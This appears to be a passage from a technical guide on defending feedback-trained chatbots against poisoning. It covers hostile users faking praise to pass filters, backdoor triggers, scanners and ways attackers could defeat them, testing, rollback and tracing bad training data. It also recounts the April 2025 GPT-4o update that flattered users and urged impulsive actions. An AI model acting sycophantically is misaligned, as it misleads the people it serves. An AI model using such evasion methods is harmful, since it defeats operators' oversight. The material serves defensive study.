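A hostile user could evade the strict reader by clearly stating that a bad answer was right. The reader checks for vague or merely polite reactions, but it cannot detect whether a clear verdict is honest. Its error rate of 1.0% on give-ups and polite complaints is therefore a poor guide to how often the reader would accept deliberate false praise.

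Hostile users can also choose which failures to praise. Politeness leads some users to approve bad answers wherever the assistant happens to fail, but an attacker could repeatedly approve the same false claim or insecure code. As with hostile votes, the attacker would first have to get the model to produce the bad answer.

A stricter reader would let through fewer accidental errors, but it could also increase the attacker's share of the lessons if attackers know how to pass the filter. For example, if it accepts 10% of honest successes but all clearly worded false praise, 100 hostile reactions produce as many lessons as 1,000 honest successes.

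A large service is probably in less danger than the collapses after a single bad night suggest. When a reader chose the lessons, each assistant learned from at most six on its first night, so one failure could dominate the training. A service with many users would have far more lessons per update. The experiments also don't show whether false praise could teach a model a particular claim, since the main damage in WebShop was that the assistant stopped completing purchases.

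Kongsilp proposes learning from actions such as purchases, returns and cancellations, because people don't do these things out of politeness. Hostile users could still fake actions that cost little, such as keeping insecure code in a project they never intend to use. Actions that cost money would be harder to fake in large numbers.

Checking the result independently offers better protection. In *CLaaS*, Fallah, Naihin and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3-8B while simulated hostile users tried to make it break its rules. An automatic check decided whether the model had followed the rules, so the hostile users could not approve its mistakes. The model's success rate rose from 27.2% to between 43.9% and 75.2%, depending on which of three training methods was used.

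That experiment used only 100 scenarios, and its rules were easier to check than most chatbot answers. An operator can test code or look up a booking in a database, but can't check much of the advice a chatbot gives in a similar way. For those answers, the operator should limit how many reactions each account can contribute and leave uncertain reactions out of training.

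## Testing an updated model and undoing a bad update

Some poisoned examples will get past the filters, so the operator should test each updated model (the candidate) before releasing it. The best comparison is with the model it would replace. When the candidate gives toxic replies to 1% of the test inputs, the update is probably the cause if the old model's rate was 0.1%, but probably not if the old rate was also 1%.

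### What to test

The operator can run both models on the same four sets of inputs:

| Test inputs | What they can reveal | What they can miss |
|---|---|---|
| A fixed set of clean inputs | Abuse or strange answers in ordinary conversation | Rare abuse, and backdoors whose triggers aren't in the set |
| Hostile inputs | Abuse that appears when the user is rude first, and weaker refusals | Polite falsehoods |
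| The topics that recent users pushed hardest | False claims that users planted through messages or votes | False claims about topics the operator didn't select |
| A general benchmark | A broad loss of knowledge or skill | Almost any change confined to one subject |

Testers can find ordinary abuse with far fewer inputs if those inputs are hostile. At the toxicity rates that Weeks and colleagues measured for BART, 200 toxic inputs would produce about 28 toxic replies after an update with a 1% injection rate, and about one after an update without poison. With 200 clean inputs, the poisoned chatbot would probably produce no toxic replies.

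The topic test has to change with every update. The operator can choose subjects that suddenly come up more often in the new messages and votes, or that a few accounts dominate. The operator can then ask the candidate plain questions about those subjects to see whether its answers have changed, and a person can check the changed answers against a reliable source. Some questions should offer a choice of two answers, because the false claims in the vote attack mostly appeared in that kind of test.

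General benchmarks are poor at detecting poisoning. After Hillel and colleagues trained a model directly on false claims, it chose those claims in 97% of two-choice tests, but its score on TinyMMLU, a short test of knowledge in many subjects, fell only from 63.2% to 62.9%. After the vote attack with false financial news, the score rose by about 2%. A general test is unlikely to cover the attacker's subject, and even if one question in 10,000 did, a wrong answer to it would lower the score by only 0.01 percentage points. Benchmarks are still worth running because they can catch accidents, such as a learning rate high enough to make the model lose much of what it had learned.

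### How many replies to test

If a behaviour occurs in a share *p* of replies, and each reply is independent of the others, the probability of seeing it at least once in *n* replies is

$$1-(1-p)^n$$

For a 95% chance of seeing it, the operator needs

$$n\ge\frac{\ln 0.05}{\ln(1-p)}$$

At a 1% injection rate, BlenderBot's highest toxicity rate on clean inputs was 0.2%. For a behaviour that occurs this often, the formula gives an *n* of 1,497. A test with 1,000 clean inputs would miss it about 13% of the time. For rare behaviours, dividing 3 by *p* gives nearly the same answer, in this case 1,500.

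If a test of 1,500 replies finds no toxic ones, the true rate is probably below 0.2%. That doesn't show the model is safe, because a service that sends a million replies a day could still send nearly 2,000 toxic ones daily. The test also has to be larger if the classifier misses some toxic replies. A classifier with a recall of 65.9% would need to check about 2,300 replies to have a 95% chance of catching a behaviour that occurs in 0.2% of them.

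Comparing how often two models show a behaviour takes more replies than seeing the behaviour once. Without poisoning, BlenderBot gave toxic replies to 0.04% of clean inputs. By a standard approximation, an operator would need about 7,300 replies from each model to have an 80% chance of distinguishing that rate from 0.20% at the usual 5% significance level. The replies should also come from many different inputs, because an operator learns little about how a model answers other questions from 1,500 replies to the same 15.

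### When the operator doesn't know the trigger

Testing an updated model can't reveal a backdoor unless some of the test inputs contain its trigger. If one in every 100,000 inputs contains the trigger, the operator needs to test about 300,000 inputs for a 95% chance of seeing the backdoor at least once, even if the trigger always works. If only the attacker would ever type the trigger, testing on ordinary inputs won't reveal the backdoor, however many the operator uses.

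Letting a model write freely may not help much in finding a backdoor. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) describes a test on a model with a backdoor related to Harry Potter. The model wrote 512 texts without a prompt. Only one was related to the backdoor, and that text would not have activated it.

Any trigger that users planted must be in the training data, which a chatbot's operator can search but someone inspecting a stranger's model usually can't. The operator can list words and phrases that are much more common in the latest batch than in earlier ones, insert each into harmless inputs, and compare the replies of the old and updated models. Testing 1,000 phrases in 20 inputs each would take 20,000 replies per model. Twenty inputs would give an 81% chance of seeing a backdoor that works 8% of the time. This test would miss triggers that are topics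 or ideas rather than fixed phrases.

#### Scanning for backdoors

Some tools search the model itself for signs of a backdoor. Microsoft's *Detecting backdoored language models at scale* (2026) describes a scanner that relies on three such signs:

- Backdoored models tend to memorise the poisoned examples, and the right prompts can make them repeat parts of these, including the trigger.
- A trigger draws the model's attention (the weight it gives to each part of the input) almost regardless of the other words, and makes its output much more predictable.
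- Part of a trigger is often enough to activate the backdoor, so the scanner doesn't have to find the exact phrase.

The scanner extracts memorised text, picks out suspicious phrases and ranks them by these signs. Microsoft tested it on models with 270 million to 14 billion parameters. *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights* (Khilar, 2026) reports that the scanner found 36 of 41 backdoored models with no false alarms. It works best when the trigger always produces the same response, and Microsoft says backdoors that produce open-ended outputs, such as insecure code, are harder to detect. The varied insults in a toxicity attack would probably be harder to detect too.

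Khilar looks for the trigger without running the suspect model. The method subtracts the weights of a trusted earlier model from those of the new one, then measures how strongly the changes in the early layers act on each token *t*. This raw score, *s*(*t*), is not much use by itself, because even two unrelated clean fine-tunes of the same model rank the tokens similarly (a correlation of 0.78). The method therefore compares the score with its mean μ(*t*) and standard deviation σ(*t*) across a few clean fine-tunes:

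$$z(t)=\frac{s(t)-\mu(t)}{\sigma(t)}$$

For all 14 ordinary backdoors on two small models, the token with the highest *z* was part of the trigger. Attackers who knew about the method could defeat it completely. One kept the early layers out of training and filled them with other changes, and another added a training penalty that suppressed the trigger's score.

A hostile user who can only chat could use neither evasion, because both require control over the training. Khilar points out that the cryptographic proofs that someone can hide a backdoor from any efficient inspection also assume an attacker who constructs the weights. But a hostile user can choose an ordinary word as the trigger, and the method is weakest on common tokens.

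These results may not carry over to large chatbots. Khilar used an artificial task and made no claims about models with much more than a billion parameters. In one study of other detectors that read only the weights, the AUC fell from 1.00 for models with 1.5 billion parameters to 0.65 for models with 7 billion. AUC is the probability that a detector gives a randomly chosen backdoored model a higher score than a clean one, so 0.5 is no better than guessing.

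Triggers that depend on meaning, such as any statement that the year is 2028, are even harder to find. Qin, Hua and colleagues tried to work backward from a known bad behaviour to such a trigger. They succeeded with simple artificial backdoors but failed in more realistic settings.

*ToxScreen* (Hughes, Xing and colleagues, 2026) provides a benchmark of roughly 800 backdoored models for testing backdoor scanners. It is designed for a defender who knows which behaviour to look for but has no training data and no trusted earlier model. A chatbot operator normally has both, and should use them before relying on a scanner.

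### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

The best-documented case of a bad update passing its tests did not involve an attack. On 24 April 2025, OpenAI began releasing a version of GPT-4o in ChatGPT that turned out to be sycophantic, meaning it flattered users and agreed with them too readily. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the model also validated users' doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act impulsively.

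Votes from ordinary users were part of the cause. The update added a reward based on thumbs up and thumbs down, and users sometimes prefer agreeable answers. It also changed how the model used memory and newer data. OpenAI believes these changes, which had looked beneficial separately, together weakened the main reward signal that had kept sycophancy in check. In an earlier, shorter post, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI blamed too much focus on short-term feedback.

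OpenAI's standard tests of the update generally looked good, as did the A/B test, in which a small number of users tried the new model. Some expert testers said the model's behaviour "felt" slightly off, though they were more concerned about tone and style than about sycophancy. None of the release tests measured sycophancy. OpenAI weighed the testers' impressions against the favourable results and released the update.

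The A/B test was not a fully independent check. OpenAI lists votes among the measures it uses in such tests, so a model that had learned to win votes would probably do well. The same overlap could help a model trained on hostile votes pass the test. An operator that trains on votes should therefore judge the candidate model partly by something else, such as trained reviewers' assessments of whether its answers are true and useful.

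OpenAI finished releasing the update on Friday, 25 April. By Sunday, it had concluded that the model wasn't behaving as intended. Late that night it changed the system prompt, the instructions that the model receives before each conversation, which reduced the problem without changing the weights. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours because it wanted to keep the service stable.

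OpenAI then added tests for sycophancy to its release process. It also said it would treat problems with deception, reliability or personality as reasons to block a release, even when the evidence was a tester's judgement rather than a score. This rule could also help against poisoning, since a tester may notice a strange answer on a subject that no automated test covers.

### What an operator needs to undo an update

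OpenAI could withdraw its update because it still had the previous model. An operator should save a checkpoint, a complete copy of the weights, for every version it releases. It should also keep the system prompt, filters and software settings used with each version, and practise switching back before an emergency.

Restoring a checkpoint does not remove the poisoned conversations from the logs, so they could enter the next update. To exclude them, the operator needs a record of each update:

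- the checkpoint it started from and the training settings;
- the text of every example and vote it used;
- a pseudonym for the account behind each one;
- the filters' scores, and the versions of the filters that produced them.

An operator may not notice the poison until several updates later. Suppose an attack enters update 10 and the operator discovers it after update 14. If each version was trained from the previous one, versions 10 to 14 may all carry the damage. The operator has to return to version 9 and retrain on the later data without the attacker's contributions. It should also set aside conversations with the damaged versions until someone has checked them, because those conversations contain the chatbot's bad answers and users' reactions to those answers.

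Repairing the weights directly is less reliable than returning to an earlier version of the model. When Khilar restored every weight that the detection method had read, one backdoor still worked 97% of the time. The method had found a trace of the backdoor but not the part of the model that produced it. Microsoft cites Anthropic research in which several kinds of safety training failed to remove backdoors.

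To limit the risk to users' privacy, the operator can delete the full record after a fixed number of updates. This period should be longer than the operator usually takes to discover a bad update. Once the record is deleted, the operator can still restore an old checkpoint, but it can no longer remove one account's contributions and keep the rest.

Storing only hashes (short codes computed from the text) is not enough for an investigation, because a hash can confirm that two messages are identical but can't show what they contained. In *Which Rollout Taught It That?*, Nautiyal (2026) tried to trace a behaviour to individual training examples, but the training logs contained hashes instead of text, so part of the study had to use newly generated answers.

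### Tracing a behaviour to its training examples

If the operator knows the model has learned something bad but doesn't know who taught it, the operator can try to find the training examples responsible. *Probe-Based Data Attribution* (Xiao and Aranguri, 2026) did this for OLMo 2, an open model whose developers published its training data. After preference tuning, the 7-billion-parameter version sometimes complied with harmful requests if they came with a harmless formatting instruction, such as a word limit. It still refused the same requests without the instruction, which is how safety tests normally present them.

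This behaviour came from mistakes, not deliberate poisoning, in the 378,341 answer pairs used for preference tuning. Some pairs marked a harmful answer as better than a refusal.

The tracing method uses activations, the numbers that a model computes internally as it reads text. Let *ā*(*p*, *r*) be the average activation, in one layer of the model before preference tuning, while it reads response *r* to prompt *p*. If the model gave response $r_0$ before the update and $r_1$ after it, the change in behaviour is

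$$v_{\text{behaviour}}=\bar a(p,r_1)-\bar a(p,r_0)$$

For a training pair *d* with preferred answer $r_d^+$ and rejected answer $r_d^-$, the corresponding difference is

$$v_d=\bar a(p_d,r_d^+)-\bar a(p_d,r_d^-)$$

The method averages the first difference over 150 prompts that show the bad behaviour. It then ranks the training pairs by how closely their own differences point in the same direction. Xiao and Aranguri tested the ranking by changing the data and retraining the model:

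| Change to the training data | Harmful replies |
|---|---|
| None | 7.63% |
| Removing 30,000 random pairs | 6.67% |
| Removing the 30,000 highest-ranked pairs | 2.86% |
| Reversing the verdicts in 30,000 random pairs | 4.96% |
| Reversing the verdicts in the 30,000 highest-ranked pairs | 1.66% |
| Removing all pairs from the four most suspect sources | 1.17% to 3.28%, depending on the ranking method |

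Removing the highest-ranked pairs worked much better than removing random ones, so the method had found many of the examples that mattered. But it was not very selective, since 30,000 pairs are about 8% of the dataset. Reversing the verdicts on random pairs also helped somewhat, and reversing them on the highest-ranked pairs lowered the model's score on a mathematics test from 72.5% to about 68%.

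The last row shows why an operator should record where each example came from. Twenty language models wrote the answers, and some wrote far more of the suspect ones than others. A chatbot operator could compare user accounts in the same way, though an attacker with many accounts would be harder to spot.

Ranking the whole dataset cost about $30 in computing time, compared with $320 for a gradient-based method and $500 for having a language model judge every pair. These figures don't include retraining.

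Tracing can also appear to work when it doesn't. Nautiyal planted a behaviour in a 1.5-billion-parameter model by giving extra reward to answers that contained a nonsense word. Several gradient methods found the responsible answers at more than four times the rate of random guessing. But in two of three runs, ranking training steps by the size of their gradients, without any information about the behaviour, did at least as well as the best of these methods. The methods had mostly identified the steps that changed the model a lot. Within those steps, they were hardly better than chance at finding the responsible answers.

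Retraining gave a clearer result. In an earlier, closely matched experiment, retraining without the rewarded answers cut the planted behaviour by 35, 15 and 30 percentage points in three runs, while removing the same number of other answers had no effect. An operator who suspects a group of accounts can make the same comparison by training one model without those accounts' examples and another without the same number of randomly chosen examples. If only the first model improves, the suspicion is probably right.

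Repeating the comparison is best, because training results vary even with identical settings. Nautiyal ran 20 tests on each of three models trained with the same settings, and the planted behaviour appeared in 100%, 40% and 70% of them. *From Reweighting to Rewriting* (2026) likewise cites several studies in which estimates of an example's influence only weakly matched what happened when researchers removed examples or changed their weight in training.

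### Fast updates and slow checks

An operator that updates its model every five hours, as Cursor does, can still run automated tests on every candidate, because generating a few thousand test replies takes little time. Reading the replies, investigating accounts and waiting for users to notice problems take longer. OpenAI needed about two days after the full release to conclude that the GPT-4o update was bad. In that time, an operator on a five-hour schedule would have released nine or ten more versions.

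Comparing each candidate only with its predecessor can hide a gradual decline. An operator that updates its model every five hours releases about 34 versions a week. If each version raised the toxicity rate by 0.05 percentage points, a test of 1,500 replies would be very unlikely to detect any single increase, but the rate would rise by 1.7 points in a week. The operator should also compare each candidate with an older version that has passed a full review.

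Frequent testing also produces more false alarms. A test that wrongly flags 5% of good updates would raise one or two false alarms a week on this schedule, and 20 such tests would raise more than 30. Staff may start to ignore the alarms. Repeating a failed test on new inputs before anyone investigates would remove most of the false alarms with little extra effort.

Users' reactions may also arrive too late to help. Jackson and colleagues say that Composer now receives feedback within an hour of suggesting an edit, but they expect future agents to work for hours before returning to the user. The next version could then be in use before people have judged the previous one's work.

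An operator could keep releasing often but wait a few days before training on new conversations. The delay would leave time to find coordinated accounts and check suspicious topics. Waiting would hurt Cursor's training, which relies on fresh data, but should have little effect on a chatbot that imitates its users' messages.
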